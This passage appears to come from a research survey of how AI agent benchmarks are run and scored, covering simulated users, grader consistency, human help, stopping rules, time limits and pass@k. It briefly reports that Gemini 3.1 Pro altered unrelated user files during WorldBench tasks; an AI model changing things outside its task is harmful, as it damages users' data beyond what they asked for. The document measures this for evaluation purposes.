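The simulated customers often broke their own instructions, including in 24.4% of the attempts that the agent passed. Most often they volunteered information too early. One opened the conversation with a name and telephone number that the agent was supposed to ask for. This hardly affected the pass rate, but in successful attempts the agent made about one fewer tool call on average.

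Randomness in the simulated customer's wording seems to matter less than the choice of model. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents resist attacks, ran its simulated customer at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0, with 1,575 attempts at each. The agents passed 71.6%, 71.9% and 73.0% of attempts, respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. Setting the customer's temperature to zero is therefore no good replacement for naming the model that plays the customer, although the two studies used different tasks and agents.

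Even a consistent simulated customer may be a poor stand-in for people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 τ-bench shop tasks according to how often GPT-4o had solved them with a simulated customer. They used three tasks for each possible score from zero to five successes in five attempts, so the average success rate was 50%. With American participants as customers, the agent's average was similar, at 45.2%, but its results on some groups of tasks differed much more. It succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had never solved in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on those it had solved three times out of five.

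Part of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from how the tasks were selected. A task that the agent solves 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, so the agent failed some of the "impossible" tasks through bad luck. Luck is a weaker explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, because GPT-4o averaged about 68% over all the shop tasks and chance should have pulled the result up toward that average. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, though, because there were only three tasks at each level. More simulated runs would not bring the score closer to the score with human customers.

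### Graders that disagree with themselves

A test script usually gives the same result on the same files, but many tasks, such as writing a report, need a grader that can judge quality. Language models now do much of this grading. When Huang and colleagues graded one finished run of EverydayBench five times, the total score ranged from 85.52% to 86.26%.

The grading method made a much larger difference. On 50 saved attempts, the full method, which combines automatic checks, checks of cited pages and a detailed rubric, gave an average score of 50.1%. The same rubric without the checks gave 66.7%, and a single general prompt gave 61.0%. When each method graded the same attempt again, the score typically varied by 1.4, 2.6 and 4.5 points respectively. Averaging repeated gradings would reduce that variation, but the gap of almost 17 points between the first two methods would remain.

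As with agents, a grader's individual verdicts can change between runs even when the total score barely moves. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge which of two models had better answered each of 500 prompts, then repeated the test with the same answers and the temperature at zero. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of prompts. The answers came from a chatbot test, not from agents, but the share is close to the estimated one-fifth of results that change between two agent runs on SWE-bench Verified.

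The problem grows when a pass depends on many separate judgments. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), agents carry out open-ended research, and a grader rates each submission on a long list of criteria. A submission must satisfy every criterion at a given level to pass that level, so one changed rating can change the overall grade. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each graded the same 52 submissions four times. Astra gave the same overall grade all four times to 86.5% of them, and Opus to 57.7%. Opus rated individual criteria more consistently than Astra, but the ratings it changed more often decided the overall grade.

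*Into the Unknown* uses a majority vote of four gradings by GPT-6 Astra, which reduces random disagreement but can't remove a grader's consistent preferences. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first can survive averaging over repeated trials. It also found that one judge agreed with itself 86% of the time at temperature 1, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time.

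Only comparison with an outside standard can reveal a constant error of this kind. *Into the Unknown* compared its automatic grading with scientists' opinions. The two agreed on all 41 judgments about whether a submission had met the research direction it was given, but only about 69% of the time on criticisms of scientific quality and impact that the criteria covered.

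## What happens to scores when no human may help the agent?

Human help can affect an agent's score as much as the machines and graders do, and unattended runs are meant to exclude it. In a 2024 comparison on 33 security tasks, an agent built on GPT-4o solved three times as many tasks with a person's help as without it. The comparison combined several kinds of help, which affect scores in different ways.

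### Six kinds of help

| What the person does | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Splits the task into smaller ones | The score no longer covers planning |
| Gives hints or points out mistakes | The score includes the person's knowledge |
| Carries out some steps | The score covers only the remaining steps |
| Approves actions | Little effect if the person approves everything, but a refusal is a hint |
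| Repairs the environment | No effect if the repair only restores what the benchmark promises every agent |
| Chooses among outputs | The score becomes a best-of-several score |

In the calendar example, a person who tells the agent to look at the leap-year rule has diagnosed the bug for it, which may be the hardest part of the repair. Telling the agent to reproduce the fault, find the line responsible and then fix it reveals nothing about the bug, but does the agent's planning for it.

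Whether repairing the environment counts as help depends on the task. Restarting a crashed container only gives the agent what it should have had. But some benchmarks test whether an agent can get old research code to run, and a person who installs a missing package for it is doing part of that task. Stopping a bad attempt by hand and starting again has much the same effect as choosing among outputs.

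People can also help an agent before the run by splitting up its task. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, the models Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 designed proteins for 15 targets, and more than 20% of each model's designs succeeded. When Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, over multiple 24-hour sessions, its success rate was 35.1%, though extra working time may account for part of the difference. Anthropic describes human involvement as minimal beyond the initial prompt, so an almost unattended run can still benefit from human planning. A rule against help during the run doesn't prevent this, and other teams can account for it only if they can read the prompt.

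### AutoPenBench: 21% alone, 64% with help

The 2024 comparison used penetration tests, in which a tester looks for weaknesses in a computer system by attacking it with the owner's permission. Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024), in *AUTOPENBENCH*, built 33 isolated target systems. Twenty-two resemble exercises from cybersecurity courses, and 11 contain publicly disclosed flaws in real software. An agent succeeds if it finds text hidden on the target. The team tested GPT-4o at temperature zero with a fixed seed, in one harness that worked alone and another that took instructions from a person.

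| Tasks | Number of tasks | Solved alone | Solved with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course exercises | 22 | 27% | 59% |
| Real-world flaws | 11 | 9% | 73% |
| All | 33 | 21% | 64% |

Luck cannot explain the overall gap. Even if each agent had a 50% chance of passing every task, the difference between their totals would have a standard deviation of only about 12 points.

The person's contribution to the gap is much less clear. The agent that worked alone received the whole task at once. The assisted agent received one sub-task at a time and wrote a report after each, which the person used to choose the next instruction. In one sample instruction, the person tells the agent that it has made a mistake and should correct it. The person was therefore planning, revising the plan and catching errors.

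The harness also erased the assisted agent's working memory after each sub-task and left only the report, so the model had less irrelevant text to read. Gioacchini and colleagues say the smaller sub-tasks were a main advantage of the assisted agent and that clearing the memory helped it keep track of its situation. A program could clear the memory without a person, and could hand out sub-tasks written beforehand, as the earlier security benchmark Cybench does. Without tests that add these features one at a time, it is impossible to tell how much of the 43-point difference came from the person and how much from the harness.

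Help also changed which tasks were hard. Without it, the agent did better on the course exercises than on the real-world flaws, but with help it did better on the flaws. Successes rose from one in five to four in five on access-control exercises, but only from none to one in four on cryptography. These groups are tiny, but they suggest that subtracting a fixed number of points from an assisted score won't give a good estimate of the unattended one.

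The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4o dates from 2024. A stronger model may plan well enough that a person has less to add.

### Twenty-five sessions with a newer agent

A 2026 study of people working with GPT-5.4 gives some idea of what stronger agents still need. It grew out of CORE-Bench, in which an agent must rerun a published paper's code and report a result. The corrected version has 39 tasks. Working unattended, Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 in one harness, and several agents built on OpenAI's models solved 38.

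*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used 20 papers from outside the benchmark, half from machine learning and half from social science. Over 50 sessions, five researchers tried to reproduce one result from each paper. They worked without AI in 25 sessions and with GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness in the other 25. The agent could run commands without approval, but it was prompted to stop and consult the researcher after two or three failed attempts to fix the same error.

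In 19 of the 25 collaborative sessions, the agent did all the work after the researcher had started the machine and the agent. The researchers recorded 30 substantive obstacles across 11 sessions. Ten of them required human intervention, and all ten occurred in five sessions.

In some of these interventions, the researcher supplied judgement that the agent lacked. In one session the agent ran the code on the wrong sample of the data, and the researcher told it to check the paper. In another it estimated that training 40 models would take more than ten days and agreed with the researcher to use models that were already trained. In other interventions, the researcher did little more than give permission. When the agent hit an obscure crash, it suggested switching to the older version of the programming language R named in the paper's instructions, and this worked once the researcher approved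 it.

The ten interventions did not necessarily prevent ten failures, because the sessions would probably have ended differently from one another without the researcher. The agent that had already thought of the older R version might well have succeeded alone, while the one with the wrong data might have reported a wrong number that nobody questioned.

The results do allow rough limits on how often the agent would have succeeded alone. In 18 of the 25 collaborative sessions, the reproduced value matched the published one exactly or within a tolerance. If help made no difference, the agent alone would also have succeeded in 18, or 72%. If all six sessions with human input were among the 18 and would have failed without it, the agent would have succeeded in 12, or 48%. (This assumes that help never did harm.)

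Both figures are far below 97%, but that doesn't make the benchmark score wrong. CORE-Bench tasks come from code that someone has already verified will run, and the benchmark's developers have corrected or removed questions with faulty answers. The 20 papers had no such guarantee, and earlier reviewers had judged two of them not perfectly reproducible, so some of the seven failures may be due to problems in the papers. An almost perfect unattended score shows that an agent can do the work when the code runs and the question is clear, but it gives little information about how often the agent will need someone to choose the right data or decide how much computing a result is worth.

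The figures on help are also imprecise. If the sessions are independent, 19 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate between about 57% and 89%. The researchers were co-authors of the study and judged for themselves what counted as a substantive blocker. When the team searched the session logs with an AI model's help, using a broader definition, it counted 122 obstacles instead of 30. Ten of the 30 blockers (a third) needed a person, but the same ten interventions would be 8% of the 122 obstacles.

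### Putting a price on help

Some evaluators allow help but limit it. In *APT-Agent*, Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) compared their unattended penetration-testing system with two earlier ones. Script Kiddie also works unattended, but PentestGPT needs a person to carry out its suggestions and report the results. The person could copy and paste text and write simple prompts that followed PentestGPT's feedback, but could not contribute expert knowledge. Any run that needed more than three human interventions counted as a failure.

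All three systems used GPT-4o and attempted seven targets ten times each. APT-Agent succeeded in 59 of 70 runs (84%), Script Kiddie in 34 (49%) and PentestGPT in 13 (19%).

The limit prevents a person from steering a weak agent all the way to success, but it is crude because it counts a single word of approval the same as a long correction. The first three interventions carry no penalty, and the fourth fails the whole task. The rule also leaves open whether pasting one command counts as an intervention. If it does, PentestGPT could succeed only on tasks that needed very few exchanges, and its 19% would partly reflect the limit.

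A fuller report would show how an agent's success rate depends on the amount of help it gets. Let *S*(*h*) be the share of tasks that the agent completes with at most *h* interventions. A single score from runs that allow up to three interventions gives only *S*(3), but *S*(0), *S*(1) and *S*(2) can be calculated from a log of the same runs. The *S*(0) calculated this way may be lower than the true unattended score, because a person sometimes steps in before the agent has had time to recover by itself.

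The number of interventions also doesn't measure the helper's skill. *PentestAgent* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise compared an automated system with PentestGPT, which an undergraduate with limited experience operated on ten targets and a more experienced doctoral student operated on eleven others. Any difference in PentestGPT's results between the two sets could come from the targets or the operator. Speed depends on the operator too. The automated system took 220 seconds on average to gather information about a target in the second set, while PentestGPT took 1,199, which Shen and colleagues attribute to human involvement.

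The PentestAgent paper scores each of three stages as if the earlier ones had succeeded, which is a less obvious kind of help. On one target, the agent completed the second stage but neither the first nor the third. These scores help locate an agent's weaknesses, but in an unattended attempt, failure at the first stage could have ended the work. The rate for the whole process, 74.2% with GPT-4 on the paper's main set of targets, is the one to compare with other unattended scores.

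### "Only high-level direction"

Benchmarks can set their rules on human help beforehand, but when a company announces a scientific result, outsiders have to work out afterwards what people contributed. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a find that Claude agents had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a system of repeated DNA sequences in bacteria that became the basis of gene editing. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the new pattern was in the DNA of viruses.

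A scientist at the University of Copenhagen soon questioned whether Anthropic's AI had made the breakthrough independently, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, identifies him as Mario Rodríguez Mestre. He wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations with Claude, but the company denies this.

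Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Media Monitor* reports that 950 agents worked for 21 hours and flagged a repeating pattern around a known enzyme. One biologist argued in a widely shared post that finding such a pattern is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. Human scientists run the experiments in Anthropic's laboratory.

An unattended run would show that nobody steered the agents during the search, but it would not settle the whole dispute, because an agent that already had the answer from someone else's work could still arrive at it without help. The phrase "high-level direction" also does not specify how much the instructions narrowed the search. It could cover both "look for something new" and "look for unusual repeats near this family of enzymes", though the second leaves far less for the agents to find. Anthropic also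 says that agents collaborate with people in every step of its new way of doing research. That is compatible with light direction during this search, but neither description is precise enough for another laboratory to repeat the work with the same amount of help.

### Scores for assisted use

A good argument for measuring assisted work is that many people will use agents with help, so a score without help describes a situation those users will never be in. Anthropic expects expert protein designers to get better results than its own campaign did, especially if they actively guide Claude. The unattended figure may therefore be too low for a laboratory with such experts.

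However, an assisted score measures the person and the agent together, so it has to be compared with what the person can do alone. If the person helping on AutoPenBench could have solved 80% of the tasks alone, a joint score of 64% would mean that the agent hindered them, but if they could have solved only 30%, it would mean that the agent helped a great deal. The two AutoPenBench scores cannot distinguish these cases.

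The CORE-Bench study can make this comparison, because the same researchers also worked without AI. To allow for difficult papers and slow researchers, Nadgir and colleagues fitted the model

log(duration) = α + β × manual + paper effect + researcher effect + error

where "manual" is 1 for a session without AI and 0 otherwise. The estimate of β was 0.7485, and e^0.7485 is 2.11, so the researchers took about twice as long without the agent. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.8 times. The true gain may be larger, because five manual sessions reached the three-hour limit and no collaborative session did.

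The evidence that the agent also made success more likely is weak. Researchers reproduced the published value in 15 of 25 sessions working alone and 18 of 25 with the agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The main benefit measured was therefore speed, which a success rate alone would not show.

An evaluator of assisted use needs several helpers who resemble the intended users, because a single helper's skill would shift the results of every run in the same direction. The evaluator also needs a written rule about what the helpers may do and a record of what they did.

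### The missing experiment

There is very little controlled evidence on how scores change when evaluators remove only human help. Gioacchini and colleagues changed the agent's memory and the task structure along with the help. Li and colleagues compared different systems, as did Shen and colleagues. Nadgir and colleagues measured what happens when a person loses the agent, so their results don't show how an agent scores without human help.

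A cleaner experiment would save the state of the machine and the conversation each time an agent asked for help, and then continue from two copies. A person would answer in one copy, while in the other the harness would send a fixed reply that no help was available and that the agent should use its own judgement. The difference in success rates would measure how much the answers helped. This design would miss help that the agent never asked for, such as the correction about the wrong data, so some runs would also need a person who could interrupt.

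Unattended benchmarks also need a fixed reply for when the agent asks for help. The prompt in the CORE-Bench study told GPT-5.4 to stop and ask when it was stuck. With nobody there, it could have left a session waiting for an answer until time ran out, even if the agent had already thought of a solution that worked. Removing the person but keeping such a prompt will therefore underestimate the agent, while rewriting the prompt as well changes two things at once.

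## Who may stop a long run, and how is a stopped run scored?

Even if an agent's requests for help get a fixed reply, a researcher who watches the log and never messages the agent can still change its score by choosing when to end an attempt.

A person may stop a run because the agent seems to be going in circles, the bill is growing, or another experiment needs the machine. The decision depends on how much of the trajectory they see, what they know about the task and how patient they are, and no settings file records any of that. Another team can therefore copy the model, the harness and the tasks but still be unable to reproduce the person's judgment. That person becomes a hidden part of the system being tested, because they have to predict from an unfinished attempt whether the agent will succeed.

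### Restarts and abandoned attempts

Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts. An observer recognises half of the failing attempts before they end and restarts each of them once. If the new attempts also succeed 40% of the time, the score becomes

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.52

The observer has given no hints, and each task still has one result on record, yet the agent appears 12 points better.

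This calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard. If the agent always solves 40 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 60, restarts add nothing. In general, if *p*ᵢ is the probability of success on task *i* and the observer spots a share *q* of the failures, the gain is

(*q*/*N*) Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

The same sum determines how much scores vary between runs. For a typical agent on SWE-bench Verified, the sum came to about 56 over 500 tasks, so an observer who spots half the failures would add about 5.6 points to the score, nearly four times the usual standard deviation between runs.

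An observer can also stop an attempt that would have succeeded. If this happens to a quarter of the successes and they are scored as failures, a 40% success rate becomes 30%. Slow successes are easy to misjudge. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 tasks on which agents can work for at least 12 hours, describes an agent built on GPT-5.5 that had to recreate the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. After its broad changes to the signal processing stopped helping, an observer might have ended the attempt at hour four, but in the next hour the agent found the main source of error and made its largest gain.

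### Dropping stopped attempts, or repeating them

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 and fails 30, and somebody stops the other 20 attempts. The score is 50% if the stopped attempts count as failures, and 50/80, or 62.5%, if the team drops them. If nobody had stopped them, the score could have been anything from 50% to 70%. The 62.5% score is right only if the stopped attempts would have succeeded as often as the others.

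Attempts that run out of time usually score lower than the rest. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the harness stops an agent after five hours and the grader scores the files the agent has produced. Attempts that reached the limit averaged 20.7 out of 100, against 33.2 for the others. Agents reached it about twice as often in the hardest group of tasks as in the two easier ones. Only 3.8% of attempts were affected, so dropping them would raise the average by half a point.

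Timeouts are far more common on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Buchanan and colleagues found that they ended more than half of all failed attempts. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Claude Code, although the models also differed between harnesses. If two agents each solved 60% of the tasks, and timeouts ended 18% of one agent's failed attempts and 68% of the other's, excluding the timed-out attempts would raise their scores to 65% and 82% respectively.

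In EverydayBench, when a timeout or an execution error interrupts an attempt, Huang and colleagues exclude it and rerun the task until an attempt finishes cleanly. An attempt that finishes with missing or invalid output scores zero and stays in the results. Rerunning makes sense after an outage at the model provider, because the outage is not evidence about the agent. But an agent may also time out because it is slow or stuck, and rerunning then gives it extra chances on the tasks it finds hardest.

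A made-up benchmark with 50 easy and 50 hard tasks shows the size of the possible bias.

| Tasks | Solved | Failed | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Hard | 20% | 30% | 50% |

If timeouts count as failures, the agent scores 50%. If the team reruns each timed-out task until an attempt finishes, the agent solves 80/95 of the easy tasks and 20/50 of the hard ones, for an average of 62%. If the team drops the timeouts, the score is 69%, because many of the hard tasks are left out of the average.

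Retries probably bias most agents' EverydayBench scores only slightly. The benchmark allows 50 minutes for each of an attempt's two steps, and all but one of the 23 agents averaged under nine minutes per task, although these averages presumably exclude attempts that timed out. The exception, Qwen3.7-Plus, averaged 13 minutes with a standard deviation of 29 minutes, so retries are more likely to have helped it.

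The opposite rule is also biased. *PAST-Bench* (2026), which tests personal assistants, gives zero to any attempt that times out or crashes and never repeats it, so a fault in the test infrastructure can count against the agent. Banerjee and colleagues use a fairer rule on CRM-Agent-Bench, where they exclude only infrastructure errors, though a container killed for using too much memory can be either an infrastructure error or the agent's failure.

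### Turns, minutes, tokens and repeated actions

Any team can apply an automatic limit, provided it knows the number. What the limit measures still matters.

A turn limit does not depend on the speed of the server. In *WorldBench*, Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 steps for each of 1,600 office tasks in seven languages, with one action per step. Although the reference solutions take only two to five steps, the share of attempts that reached the limit ranged from 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 58% for the small model EuroLLM-9B. EuroLLM-9B's successful attempts took 19.5 steps on average, so a higher limit might have turned some of its failures into successes. Liu and colleagues justify the same limit more clearly for AgentAbstain, noting that its longest tasks involve 18 actions. The amount of work in a turn also varies. Where the harness allows it, one agent may put twenty commands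 in a script and run them in a single turn, while another takes twenty turns to run the same commands.

WorldBench also stops an agent that takes the same action five times in a row. Between 1% and 8% of each model's attempts neither finished normally nor reached 30 steps, and these should be the ones this check stopped. This simple check ends the most basic loops, but it would miss an agent that alternates between two useless actions. On other benchmarks, it might stop an agent that was sensibly checking whether a long calculation had finished.

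Time limits match what most users care about, but they also make scores depend on the hardware and the model service. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents that ran its larger and smaller models on different machines, the time limit stopped 12.6% of the larger model's attempts on one set of tasks and 8.7% on another, but only 0.3% of the smaller model's. Making the larger model faster could therefore raise its score without improving its code. PAST-Bench compares several harnesses with the same model but allows one, Agent-Zero, 1,200 seconds and the others 300, so differences in their scores may partly reflect the extra time.

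Limits on tokens or money do not depend on speed, but a token limit and a dollar limit can favour different models. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database, with 4 to 18 hours for each. GPT-6 Astra averaged 89 million tokens and $235 per attempt, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 211 million tokens and $105. A limit of 100 million tokens would cut short a typical attempt by Fable but not one by Astra, and a limit of $150 would do the reverse. Prices also change, so the same dollar limit may buy a different amount of work next year.

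Benchmarks also differ in how they treat unfinished work. *TML-Bench* (2026), which sets data-science problems, records a timeout even if the agent has already written a submission file. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) likewise counts any software repair attempt longer than two hours as unresolved.

| Benchmark or study | Limit on an attempt | Treatment when the agent reaches it |
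|---|---|---|
| WorldBench | 30 steps, or five identical actions in a row | Grade the final state |
| *Agents' Last Exam* | 5 hours | Grade the files produced |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Time limit set for each task | Grade the final state |
| *TML-Bench* | 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds | Record a timeout |
| *Timeout Cascades* | 250 steps or 2 hours | Count as unresolved after 2 hours |
| *PAST-Bench* | 300 or 1,200 seconds, plus step limits for most agents | Score zero after a timeout |
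| EverydayBench | 50 minutes for each of two steps | Exclude and repeat |

An attempt that times out can still pass if its final state is graded. Buchanan and colleagues graded timed-out attempts on Terminal-Bench, and 11.8% of them passed because the agent had done enough before time ran out.

### Experiments that change only the limit

Several teams have measured how a limit affects scores by changing it while keeping the agent and tasks the same. Buchanan and colleagues gave agents up to 32 times the standard time on Terminal-Bench. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own basic harness. With the longer limit, most of that gap disappeared, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex had scored higher mainly because it was faster. Most of the remaining failures were not timeouts,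 so even more time would probably have changed little.

A smaller increase in the time limit had a smaller effect on EverydayBench. On 25 of its tasks, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% with a limit of 900 seconds and 79.0% with 3,000 seconds. With so few tasks, the difference may be partly due to chance.

A longer time limit can also reverse a ranking. Cole and colleagues ran six models at limits that doubled from 1/128 of the full time up to the full time. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. The two were level at a quarter, and Fable led by 10 points at the full limit. A buyer who needs results within an hour should therefore choose a different model from one who can wait overnight.

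EdgeBench found a more stable ranking when it compared five models' scores at two-hour intervals during 12-hour attempts. Every model gained between 8 and 12 points after the second hour, and their order did not change. But a further experiment on OWE-Bench suggests that an agent two hours into a 12-hour attempt may behave differently from one that has only two hours.

Cole and colleagues changed the time limit they stated to Claude Opus 5.5. When told it had eight hours instead of four, it scored 14.3 points higher on the aircraft task (95% interval 8.2 to 20.7) and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges. No attempt reached its limit, and about four-fifths of the eight-hour attempts finished within four hours. Opus had planned its work around the deadline, and often stopped after about an hour on the aircraft task when told it had four hours. GLM-5.3, by contrast, scored the same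 on that task whether told it had eight hours or sixteen. To reproduce a score, another team therefore needs to know both the time limit stated to the agent and the limit set in the harness.

A time limit can cancel the benefit of a higher turn limit. *JevSpawn* (2026) varied the number of turns that agents could take in several puzzles and games. In the number puzzle 2048, raising the limit from 36 to 108 turns let agents play longer games and increased the average score from 315 to 1,102 when there was no deadline. With a 300-second deadline and a score of zero for missing it, 85% of the 108-turn attempts timed out and the average fell to 125.

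In the 52% example, each restarted attempt had a full allowance of time. These experiments also show that a restart can lower the score if it has to fit into the remaining time. On five OWE-Bench tasks, one full-length attempt scored 5.7 points higher than the better of two half-length attempts, as judged only by tests the agent could see. On 17 EdgeBench tasks, one 12-hour attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0, while the best of six two-hour attempts scored 36.1. On long tasks, an agent builds on its earlier work, which a restart discards.

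### Terminal-Bench's eight-hour limit

Since time limits affect scores this much, a leaderboard has to enforce them. In September 2025, Terminal-Bench (2025) found that an OpenBlock Labs entry that seemed to qualify for first place had changed the time limits. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* later listed this as an instance of cheating, but noted that the company said it had not known about the rule and resubmitted shortly afterwards.

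Task writers for Terminal-Bench 2.0 set a separate limit for each task based on their own use of time and computing power, and some of these estimates were too tight. Version 4.0 replaces them with a flat limit of eight hours per task. Terminal-Bench chose its new resource settings using Anthropic's method for setting memory limits. The stated benefit is less measurement noise, since agents time out less often than on version 3.0 and the strongest models rarely or never do.

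Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time under the limit, and it used 21.6 billion tokens for its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. A generous limit also makes the score less informative about speed, because an agent that needs seven hours gets the same credit as one that needs ten minutes. Publishing the time and cost beside the score solves that problem better than a tight limit does, because readers can then apply their own cut-off.

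### Agents that stop too early

With a generous time limit, most attempts end when the agent decides it has finished. On OWE-Bench, 91% of attempts ended this way. Claude Opus 5.5 used between 60% and 75% of whatever time it had, GPT-6 Astra used nearly all of it, and Inkling used only 8% at the full limit.

Agents sometimes stop clearly too early. One EverydayBench task asked for a digest of recent research on robots and other embodied AI, drawing on at least three types of source. Qwen3.7-Plus tried a few searches, delivered eight research papers, all from the same site, and reported that it had fallen short instead of searching further. A person who replied "keep going" might have rescued the attempt, but the score would then depend partly on that person's judgement of when the work was done.

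An unattended benchmark tests the agent's own judgement, among other things, so if the agent stops early, no person should prompt it to continue, and the grader should mark the work as the agent left it. The harness may also resume the agent automatically under a fixed rule, as it did in the gravitational-wave attempt on EdgeBench, because another team can repeat a fixed rule exactly, unlike a person's encouragement.

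More work does not always help, either. Cole and colleagues gave agents another hour after full-length attempts at two OWE-Bench tasks, and scores rose by only half a point (95% interval −1.0 to 2.0). On the aircraft task, some agents kept working after reaching their best design and submitted a worse one.

### Cost and harm without a supervisor

A practical objection is that an unattended agent can waste a lot of money or do damage. Based on the average cost per attempt, GPT-6 Astra's eight attempts at each OWE-Bench task cost about $49,000 in model charges alone. An evaluator with a limited budget has good reason to stop hopeless attempts.

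The evaluator can write down beforehand what would justify stopping a run, such as a cost of $300 or a command that tries to reach a forbidden network. The harness can then enforce these rules, log each time one applies and score the attempt as the protocol specifies. For example, in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), the harness ends any command after 30 minutes and returns an error code to the model, which has already read about the limit in the tool description. The agent can then try something else, and nobody has to watch for frozen programs.

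Scoring rules can also penalize harm. Each WorldBench attempt runs on a fresh copy of the user's files, so mistakes don't damage the originals. The main score counts a task as a success only if the agent also leaves every unrelated file unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro met the requirements of 59.3% of tasks but scored 49.2%, because in some of those tasks it also changed something unrelated. If a supervisor had blocked those changes, people considering using the agent unsupervised would not have seen this ten-point difference.

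Rules can't cover every danger, so a person should still be able to stop an agent in an emergency. Evaluators can then report the time and reason for each such stop, count the attempt as a failure, and also give the score the agent would have had if all the stopped attempts had succeeded. In a benchmark of 100 tasks, one emergency stop puts these two scores one point apart, but 20 stops put them 20 points apart, which is too wide a range to separate most agents.

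## What does single-attempt accuracy measure, and what does it hide?

Most benchmarks count only one attempt per task, so they forbid restarting an attempt, which would give the agent a second try. "Single attempt" can mean that the agent gets one try at each task, which is a decision about what to measure. It can also mean that the evaluator ran the whole benchmark only once, which saves money but makes the score less precise.

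Pass@1 is an agent's success rate when it gets one try at each task. An evaluator can make ten complete runs, starting every attempt afresh, and average the ten scores. The result is still pass@1, and a better estimate of it than any single run provides. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that papers too rarely state how many runs they used. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, also recommend repeated attempts. They consider pass@1 a central measure because users want an agent to succeed the first time they ask, but point out that the average alone doesn't show how consistently the agent solves each task.

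### Four tasks, five attempts each

Repeated attempts make it possible to calculate two further measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed, both averaged over tasks. Suppose an evaluator makes *m* attempts at each of *N* tasks, and the agent succeeds *c*ᵢ times on task *i*. The standard estimates are

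pass@k = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [1 − C(*m* − *c*ᵢ, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)]

pass^k = (1/*N*) Σᵢ C(*c*ᵢ, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The formulas consider every possible group of *k* attempts and count the groups with at least one success, or with nothing but successes.

The table applies them to an agent that attempts four tasks five times each.

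| Task | Successes in five attempts | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 3 | 60% | 100% | 10% |
| C | 1 | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| D | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 45% | 65% | 27.5% |

Five attempts form ten groups of three. On task B, the agent failed only twice, so every group contains at least one success. Only one group contains all three successes. On task C, the agent succeeded once, and six of the ten groups include that success.

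Cubing the observed success rate overestimates pass^3 on average. If an agent has a 60% chance of success on each attempt at a task, three attempts will all succeed 21.6% of the time. Cubing the rate observed in five attempts gives 30.0% on average, because cubing inflates lucky results more than it reduces unlucky ones. Taking the share of three-attempt groups in which every attempt succeeded gives 21.6% on average, although the estimate for any one task can be far off, as with task B's 10%.

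The formulas also give misleading results if *m* counts something other than attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives an example in which two agents each submit one program. One program passes four of its ten unit tests and the other passes two of five. If an evaluator treats the tests as attempts, pass@5 is 97.6% for the first agent and 100% for the second. But each agent made only one attempt, and if a solution has to pass every test, both failed.

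### Equal averages, different agents

An agent that always solves the same 45 of 100 tasks has a pass@1 of 45%, and its pass@3 and pass^3 are also 45%. An agent with a 45% chance of solving each task on any attempt has the same pass@1, but its pass@3 is 83% and its pass^3 is 9%. Pass@1 hides this difference, which matters to a buyer, who could learn which tasks to give the first agent but would have to check everything the second one did.

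Real agents fall between these extremes. On SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 less than 1%. Devstral-2 with nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

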